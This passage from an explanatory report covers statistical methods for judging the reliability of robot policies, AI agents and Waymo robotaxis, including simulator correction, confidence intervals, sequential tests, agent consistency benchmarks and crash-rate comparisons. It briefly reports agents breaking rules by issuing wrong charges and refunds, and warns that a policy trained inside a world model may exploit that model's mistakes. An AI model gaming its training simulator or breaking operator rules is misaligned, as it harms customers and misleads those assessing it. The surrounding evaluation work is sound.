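The correlation between real and simulated success on that task was nevertheless 0.88 across three policies. Correlation doesn't change when every simulated result is too low by the same amount or the same factor, so a high correlation doesn't show whether the simulated failure rate is right. The simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) likewise identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a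 safety benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.91 and rightly concludes that simulation "predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is".

Even the ranking of policies in simulation is less dependable than these results suggest. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five real trials, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement. Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from the best simulator raised that simulator's correlation to 0.88. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 on general tasks but 0.74 when the comparison also included three tasks that need precise movements.

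### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Instead of using real trials to pass or fail a simulator, an assessor can use them to correct it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, the same idea that lets a few human labels correct a model's guesses about many images. Here the simulator supplies the guesses:

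1. Draw a large number of situations at random from operation, run them in simulation, and take the mean result.
2. Draw a smaller number in the same way, and test each one both in simulation and in reality.
3. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated result from the real one.
4. Add the mean of these differences to the mean from step 1.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated runs, and the mean difference over 50 pairs is −0.08. The corrected success rate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is

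√(0.3²/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/2000) ≈ 0.043

The 50 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28/50), or about 0.063. Reaching 0.043 without the simulator would take about 107 real trials. Running more simulations would hardly reduce it further, because the first term alone comes to 0.042.

The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, whatever its size or cause. How much precision it adds depends on how closely the simulated and real results in each pair agree. A standard deviation of 0.3 in their differences means that the results differ in about one pair in ten. With enough simulated runs, the method is more precise than real trials alone only if these differences vary less than the real results do.

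Hickok's pairs would not have met this condition. The simulated and real results differed in 67 of 225 pairs. Averaged over the five systems, the variance is about 0.25 for the differences and 0.19 for the real results, so the correction would have given less precise estimates than using the real results alone. A simulator can therefore rank systems perfectly without helping to estimate how often each one fails.

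Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They averaged 20 runs from slightly different starting positions to make each simulated result less noisy. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the paired results had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method therefore needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

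When the researchers left out the hardest of four starting positions for the general policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. The simulated results showed that the hard position was hard, but not which objects would cause trouble in the others. Another limitation is that the guarantee requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. The researchers had to take them from a separate online collection and filter out the kinds of object that had no real counterpart.

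A small number of pairs still cannot rule out rare failures. If 50 pairs show no disagreement, the standard-error formula gives zero for the correction, wrongly implying that it has no uncertainty. Badithela and colleagues avoid this error by using intervals that are valid for any sample size. But 50 such pairs show only that fewer than about 6% of situations pass in simulation and fail in reality.

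### Simulators that are themselves learned

Building a digital twin by hand takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly train a neural network as the simulator. This network, often called a world model, takes the current camera images and the robot's next action and generates the images that should follow. The policy under test responds to the generated images, and a person or another model watches the resulting video and judges whether the policy succeeded. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), developers of driving systems also use world models this way.

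Some results are good. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies in 100 hours of computation on one graphics processor. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations with real trials on four tasks, although all the starting positions came from the simulator's training distribution. The learned simulator in *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional simulator, and its success rates differed by only 2.8 percentage points on average. That difference doesn't include any bias the two simulators share.

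The same world model can also correlate strongly with a simulator in one comparison and weakly in another. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between success rates in the world model Ctrl-World and those in a conventional simulator, across five versions of one policy with different levels of skill. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared Ctrl-World with the same simulator using five policies of three kinds, and found that the correlation within each task averaged 0.17 across 20 tasks. Repeat runs of the conventional simulator correlated at 0.94, so random variation explains little of the gap. The protocols differ in several ways, but policies are much easier to rank when their abilities are far apart.

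Zhang and colleagues also tested whether seven world models could predict when a small change to a scene would make a policy fail. In one case, a policy always picked up a bottle at one angle but never did after the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the models predicted that the turn would help, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the predictions understated the change in success. The researchers had picked the scenes because success changed sharply there, so most errors would tend to be understatements, but these are also the conditions that a safety assessor most needs to find.

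A learned simulator's errors may also coincide with those of the system under test. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 in 100 pedestrians and a detector misses a tenth of them because its training recordings contained hardly any. These misses add 0.001 to its failure probability. A simulator trained on the same recordings might generate wheelchair users a hundred times too rarely, so the misses would add only 0.00001 in simulation. Or it might draw wheelchair users as people walking, whom the detector recognises. A hand-built simulator may lack wheelchair users too, but an engineer can find the omission by checking its list of objects.

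The evidence for shared errors is indirect. Robot policies usually learn from demonstrations in which a person completes the task, as do many world models, so neither has seen many failures. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success, especially for weak policies, and noted that training mainly on successful demonstrations can have this effect. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model showed failed grasps turning into successes. Further training reduced its average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Both results are consistent with shared errors, but a world model that had just learned too little about failure would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train several simulators whose data overlap with the policy's to different degrees, and compare their biases against real trials. Zhang and colleagues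 did not vary this overlap.

Paired real trials can correct for shared errors without anyone identifying them, because each error appears as a simulated success and a real failure. But the correction applies only to the policy in those trials. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, warns that a policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as impossible contacts between objects. Developers who train a policy this way need new real trials of the finished policy, because the simulator may be less accurate for it than for the policies they checked before.

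## Repeated trials of robots and software agents

Real trials are the only direct check on how a robot performs outside the simulator. Someone has to put the objects back before each trial, so researchers often run just 10 to 60 per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). With so few trials, even a high observed success rate leaves much uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 68% to 99%, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1% to 32%. A robot with a true success rate of 68% would have only about a 2.5% chance of 18 or more successes, and one with a true rate of 99% would have only about a 2.5% chance of 18 or fewer.

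| Result (always 90%) | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed success rate doesn't work for samples as small as 20 trials. For 18 successes in 20 trials, it gives a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 103%.

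### Keeping the conditions the same

These intervals account only for chance, but other factors can also affect the count. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two learned policies for folding a shirt, with five runs from each of five starting positions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing one policy mainly from easy positions and the other from hard ones would have produced a large but meaningless difference in success rate.

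Repeating runs from the same few starting positions also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of runs. If the starting position almost determines the outcome, 25 runs from five positions provide little more information about new positions than one run from each would. If three of the five positions lead to success, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate from new positions is 15% to 95%.

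After the lab was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran one of the policies from four of the positions. It failed all eight runs, having succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from the same positions. If nothing relevant had changed, all 13 successes would fall in the earlier runs only about once in 480 times. The interval from the earlier runs, 41% to 85%, no longer described the robot's success rate.

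One group of researchers recommends writing down what counts as success before testing. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, and they disagreed about whether it had succeeded. The group also advises alternating the policies being compared within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running, and recording how each failed run went wrong. In another test, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, which is no real difference. But one mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it, while the other always picked it up and sometimes took it to the wrong place.

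### Stopping a test early

To save time, a developer may check the results after every few trials and stop once one policy looks clearly better. This makes false positives more likely. If two policies are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Ten evenly spaced checks raise that chance to about 19%, and a developer who never stops checking will eventually find a "significant" difference. Adding trials to a finished test because its result was close causes the same problem.

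A sequential test allows for the repeated checks in advance. The version that Snyder and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum number of trials per policy and an acceptable risk of a false result, such as 50 trials and 5%.
2. Spread the risk evenly over the trials, so that each adds 0.1% to the total allowed so far.
3. Before testing, work out which pairs of success counts will justify stopping after each trial. The chance of having wrongly declared a winner must stay within the risk allowed so far, whatever success rate the two policies share.
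4. Run one trial of each policy at a time and look up the result. If the maximum passes without a decision, report that the test could not separate them.

The table shows some of their results. The first four comparisons used physical robots and a 5% risk, and the last used a simulator and a 1% risk.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials run per policy | Trials needed for a decision |
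|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: early and later versions of a policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill: unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate: two mixes of distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided |
| Carrot on a plate: two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided |
| Stacking cubes: two policies | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

For the towel, raising the maximum from 50 to 500 trials delayed the decision only from 19 trials to 23, so there is little reason to set a low maximum. The undecided comparisons are also realistic, since even a conventional one-sided test would need about 390 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 68% and 76%.

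Some sequential tests need no maximum number of trials, but they are less efficient when trials are limited. In a simulated comparison over several tasks, one such test took 554 trials, compared with 392 for the method of Snyder and colleagues. Both kinds of test show which policy is better, but not how often it fails. After 19 trials, the interval for the later towel policy's failure rate would still be about 30 percentage points wide.

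### Succeeding every time

A software agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row if its runs are independent. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

Agent benchmarks sometimes report instead the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. For eight attempts by the same agent, that is 99.999999%. This measure is useful to a programmer whose tests can identify a working solution. An airline whose agent issues refunds needs every attempt to succeed. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of a stated number of attempts succeed.

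Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how likely they are to repeat a success on the same task. One agent might have a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. On eight different tasks chosen at random, both have a 43% chance of succeeding every time. But on eight repeats of one randomly chosen task, the first still has a 43% chance and the second has a 90% chance. Retrying helps the first agent but not the second, whose developers should instead find the tasks it cannot do and give them to someone else.

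Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent attempted each task six times. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

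Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that failures were even more concentrated on particular problems when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short Python programs. The model solved 47.1% of 257 problems with one attempt and 49.4% with three. If failures had been independent and equally likely on every problem, it would have solved 85% with three attempts.

### Reliability of agents from 2024 to 2026

The most detailed study of these questions is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of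 its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They grouped 12 measures into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Main results |
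|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Low outcome consistency for all models; smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new formats and rewording | Most models coped well with tool failures and new formats, but some were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence indicates success | Recent models' confidence was closer to their average success, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
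| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe violations.

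The scores need some care. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds, but also for one on which it always fails. With only five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of zero. This doesn't affect the ranking of models, but it makes them all look somewhat more consistent than they are.

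Rabanser and colleagues' predictability measure depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. The measure is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Part of any rise in the overall score could therefore come from higher accuracy, which makes the small improvement on GAIA more striking.

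The study also used only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and other software might give different results. For τ-bench, it used only 26 tasks, so even an agent that passed all five runs of every task might be unable to do up to 11% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence.

### Longer tasks and stricter requirements

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Its researchers time human experts on software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures given in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the task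 length by a factor of more than five.

The two figures determine the fitted curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 137)^0.81)

where t is the human time in minutes. Extending this curve to 99% success gives a task length of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

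*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives good reason to distrust the extrapolation. Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as those that take 30. A developer who wants slightly better reliability than GPT-5 offers on 25-minute tasks may therefore have to shorten the tasks drastically.

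Newer systems have much longer horizons, but these are harder to measure. According to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite has few tasks that long, and their human completion times are more often guesses. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the intervals widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in the human times.

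### Combining evidence from different kinds of task

An operator usually needs one reliability figure for a mixture of tasks, some of which have had few trials. HIP-LLM, a statistical model that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed for language models, addresses this problem.

First, it weights each kind of task by its share of operation. The weights matter most when a model does much better on some kinds of task than on others. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on a harder one. Its success rate would be 87% if the harder kind made up 10% of an operator's reading tasks, and 59% if it made up 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change would lower the rate only from 89% to 85%.

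Second, HIP-LLM shares information between related tasks through a hierarchy. It groups kinds of task into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and treats the success rates within a domain as draws from a common distribution. If that distribution has mean μ and a strength equivalent to ν earlier trials, the estimate for a kind of task with C successes in N trials is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

With μ = 0.6 and ν = 30, eight successes in ten trials give an estimate of 65%, below the observed 80%. With 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 79%, because the direct evidence outweighs the evidence from the rest of the domain. In the full model, μ and ν are also uncertain, and the data update them. Success in one domain does not affect the estimate for another.

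Third, it uses a set of prior distributions instead of one. The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads in three of ten tosses. With a single moderate prior, the estimated chance of heads is 0.36. With the full set of priors, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, because it leaves out the most lopsided priors in the set. The width of the range shows the assessor how much the estimate depends on prior opinion.

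Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on artificial data with a known overall success rate of 58.6%. The data covered four kinds of task, with 100 to 1,000 trials each. When they gave the model the correct weights, its median estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. The widest 90% interval across the priors was 54.5% to 61.0%, which includes the true value. A simple model with one uninformative prior and no hierarchy gave an interval of 54.9% to 60.6%, so on these data the hierarchy and range of priors mainly made the interval slightly wider.

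The results for samples ten times as large contain an error. With the correct weights, the reported medians of 57.8% to 58.0% lie below the 90% interval of 58.3% to 60.2%, which is impossible. These results therefore cannot show how accurate HIP-LLM is with plentiful data. In the experiments on real models, the weights were the relative sizes of the benchmark datasets, not measurements of how people use the models.

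### When one task affects the next

HIP-LLM requires a fresh session for every task, which suits a benchmark but not an agent that keeps notes, changes files and works for hours. A mistaken note early in such an agent's session can cause errors in everything that follows.

An agent that does ten tasks per session might misread a setting at the start of 5% of sessions and fail all ten tasks, but succeed at every task in the other sessions. A tester who runs 20 sessions has a 36% chance of seeing no failures in 200 tasks. If the tester then treated those tasks as independent, they would claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% fail, when the true figure is 5%. Counting sessions instead gives a correct upper bound of 14%.

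Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined the effect of memory by asking a model 300 reading questions in one continuous session. To represent that effect, they recalculated the HIP-LLM estimates with the success rate for those questions raised from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%. The overall estimates shifted smoothly, and the team concluded that the method is fairly robust. But this check changes only the success rate and still treats the tasks as independent, so it does not test what happens when failures cluster.

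For dependent trials, they suggest treating each whole interaction as the unit and allowing the agent's condition to change between interactions. In the simplest such model, a Markov chain, the chance of failure depends on whether the previous task failed. If an agent fails 2% of tasks after a success and 50% after a failure, it fails 3.8% of tasks in the long run. A thousand tasks in sequence then give about as precise an estimate of that rate as 350 independent tasks. A hidden-state model assumes an unobserved condition, such as a corrupted memory, that raises the failure rate until something clears it. Pan and colleagues propose recurrent-event models, which track the failure rate over task-hours or tool calls and can include the effect of one failure making another more likely. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave extending HIP-LLM in this direction to future work.

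Agents can also fail together, as redundant components can. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed on the same tasks, so having a second agent check the first may add little protection.

The system itself may also change between trials. An agent needs retesting when its prompts, tools, permissions or reference documents change, as well as when its model does. A renamed field in a booking database could make an agent fail even if its model is the same. An agent that learns from its own work may change after every task, and Pan and colleagues propose treating each lasting change as a new version. If such changes happen daily, testers have one day to collect evidence about each version.

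## What records from deployed vehicles show

When a fleet carries the public without a driver, its trips provide data from real operation, so assessors don't have to guess its operational profile or rely on a simulator. They do need the fleet's mileage to turn its crash count into a rate, and a comparable rate for human drivers. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of the crash rates that anyone can calculate are for Waymo.

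### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published percentages and differences. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as error bars, so the intervals here are Poisson intervals calculated from the counts, on the assumption that the human rate is exact.

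| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo and human rates per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Waymo counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the same counties. These rates exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

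Both rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has also crashed once in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by human miles makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

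The reduction has stayed about the same as the fleet has grown. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and the company's figure at the end of 2025, after 170 million miles, was 82%. In the researchers' peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. These collisions also show the largest reduction in the latest figures, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169.

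These figures combine data from every software version Waymo has used. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, but this makes the 82% an average over past versions, not a measurement of the current one.

### Which crashes count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the main independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Their hardest problem was deciding which incidents to count. During those years NHTSA required reports of any physical contact, while human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and many don't report even those.

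Three researchers read the operator's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company branding on the car. At least two had to agree. Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, they judged 25 reportable and another 39 possibly reportable, and they counted all 64.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
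|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin result is based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles, and its Poisson interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with about 11 injury crashes where 68 were expected, so the early figure was probably due to chance. In San Francisco, with 25 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

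The choice of which incidents to count affects the result more than sampling error does. If Teoh and colleagues had counted only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate, while counting all 372 incidents would have put it 83% above. But Waymo would match human drivers only if about 203 of the 372 were reportable, more than three times as many as they found.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written version of the same test to the federal reports. On a sample restricted to resemble the institute's, the model classified 26.8% of all operators' incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the human readers. Increasing Waymo's 64 crashes in that proportion would give a reduction of 61% instead of 68%.

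Neither the people nor the model could account for details that an operator left out of its narrative. Jang found that 18% of crashes in which an airbag deployed were classified as not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by also checking the report's airbag field. Irrelevant changes to the text also altered the model's classification about 18% of the time.

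NHTSA raised its crash-reporting thresholds in June 2025, bringing them closer to those for police reports. Future studies will have fewer minor crashes to filter out, but a drop in reported crashes after that date doesn't mean the cars improved.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo found 82% fewer. These percentages nearly match even though the underlying crash rates are very different. Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high as Teoh and colleagues' for both its own cars and human drivers, so the differences nearly cancel out.

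Part of the gap comes from crashes that human drivers don't report. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so it raises the human rate by dividing it by 0.68. The institute doesn't adjust the police figures. The table omits Waymo's correction so that the two human rates can be compared.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles: Waymo's benchmark, correction removed | Human injury crashes per million miles: IIHS |
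|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is reassuring, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, suburbs included, while Waymo uses county data and weights it towards the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Crash rates are higher in those districts, so Waymo's approach should be the better comparison for a city taxi. But the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on the weighting, and would be 47% against the institute's rate for the area.

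Applying the institute's uncorrected rates to Waymo's latest mileage in the four cities deliberately favors human drivers. At those rates, human drivers would have about 373 police-reported injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 176 reported injury crashes of any kind, or 53% fewer, even though its count includes the most trivial injuries and the human figure leaves out all unreported ones. The choice of benchmark can considerably change the size of Waymo's advantage on these streets, but a defensible benchmark that removes the advantage would be hard to find.

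Both studies exclude freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the institute's cities occurred. Waymo has begun to use freeways but has too few miles on them for a comparison. Even on the remaining roads, Waymo's vehicles and human drivers probably drive in different places. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and none were on roads with limits above 45, compared with 20%. Nobody could correct for this, because human mileage isn't available by speed limit.

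The average for human drivers also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, that also compares Waymo with drivers of recent cars. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. No similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers exists, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

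### Fault and empty cars

Most serious Waymo crashes begin with somebody else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from another direction. In another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the remaining four the blame was mixed or unclear.

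If crashes that were not Waymo's fault are excluded, the human benchmark needs the same exclusion, since careful human drivers get rear-ended too. The crash descriptions also come from the operator. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. A language model working from the descriptions recognised only 7 of them.

Legal fault also misses some ways a robotaxi can contribute to a crash. A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may be blameless if the driver behind fails to stop, but a fleet that did this often would cause injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes, and that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often. The interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference. These results show no sign that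 Waymo's braking leads to more rear-end crashes than usual, although a smoother braking style may prevent more of them.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo. Jang estimated how much this affects severity across all operators. Among driverless crashes that met an objective severity test, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. When someone was in the automated vehicle, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes, though occupied trips may also differ in route and time of day.

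An empty car has no occupants to injure, which is a real benefit but isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo answers this objection well with its airbag data, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag are down 82%, the same as injury crashes.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal one involving a car with nobody in it. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. A Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its left rear corner, according to a copy of the company's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA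 SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the road, and a car in the next lane struck him. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that the driver of that car fled.

There seems to be no official list of fatal Waymo crashes, but Waymo's own figures limit how many there can be. Waymo counts only about three crashes involving serious injury or death, apparently two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so at most one more fatal crash could be among them. The total could still rise, because Waymo does not add a crash to this category until it obtains the police report.

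A suitable human rate has to count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on similar roads. The usual US figure of deaths per mile counts people and includes freeways. In the institute's four cities, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's mileage, that rate gives

271.3 million × 4,895 / 222 billion ≈ 6

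At the human rate, Waymo's fleet would be expected to have had six fatal crashes, and two are known. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's underlying rate could be anywhere from 4% to 120% of the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. One more known crash would raise that figure to 15%, the chance of three or fewer.

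The benchmark is as uncertain here as it was for injuries. If human drivers on Waymo's slow city streets had half as many fatal crashes per mile as average, three would be expected, and two would be unremarkable. If the dense districts where Waymo works were 50% more dangerous than average, nine would be expected, and the chance of two or fewer would be below 1%.

The record for Waymo's cars leans towards fewer deaths but doesn't yet support a claim that they reduce deaths. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish a separate fatality rate. Zipper's (2026) scepticism in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* therefore still holds for deaths, though it is much harder to defend for Waymo's injury crashes.

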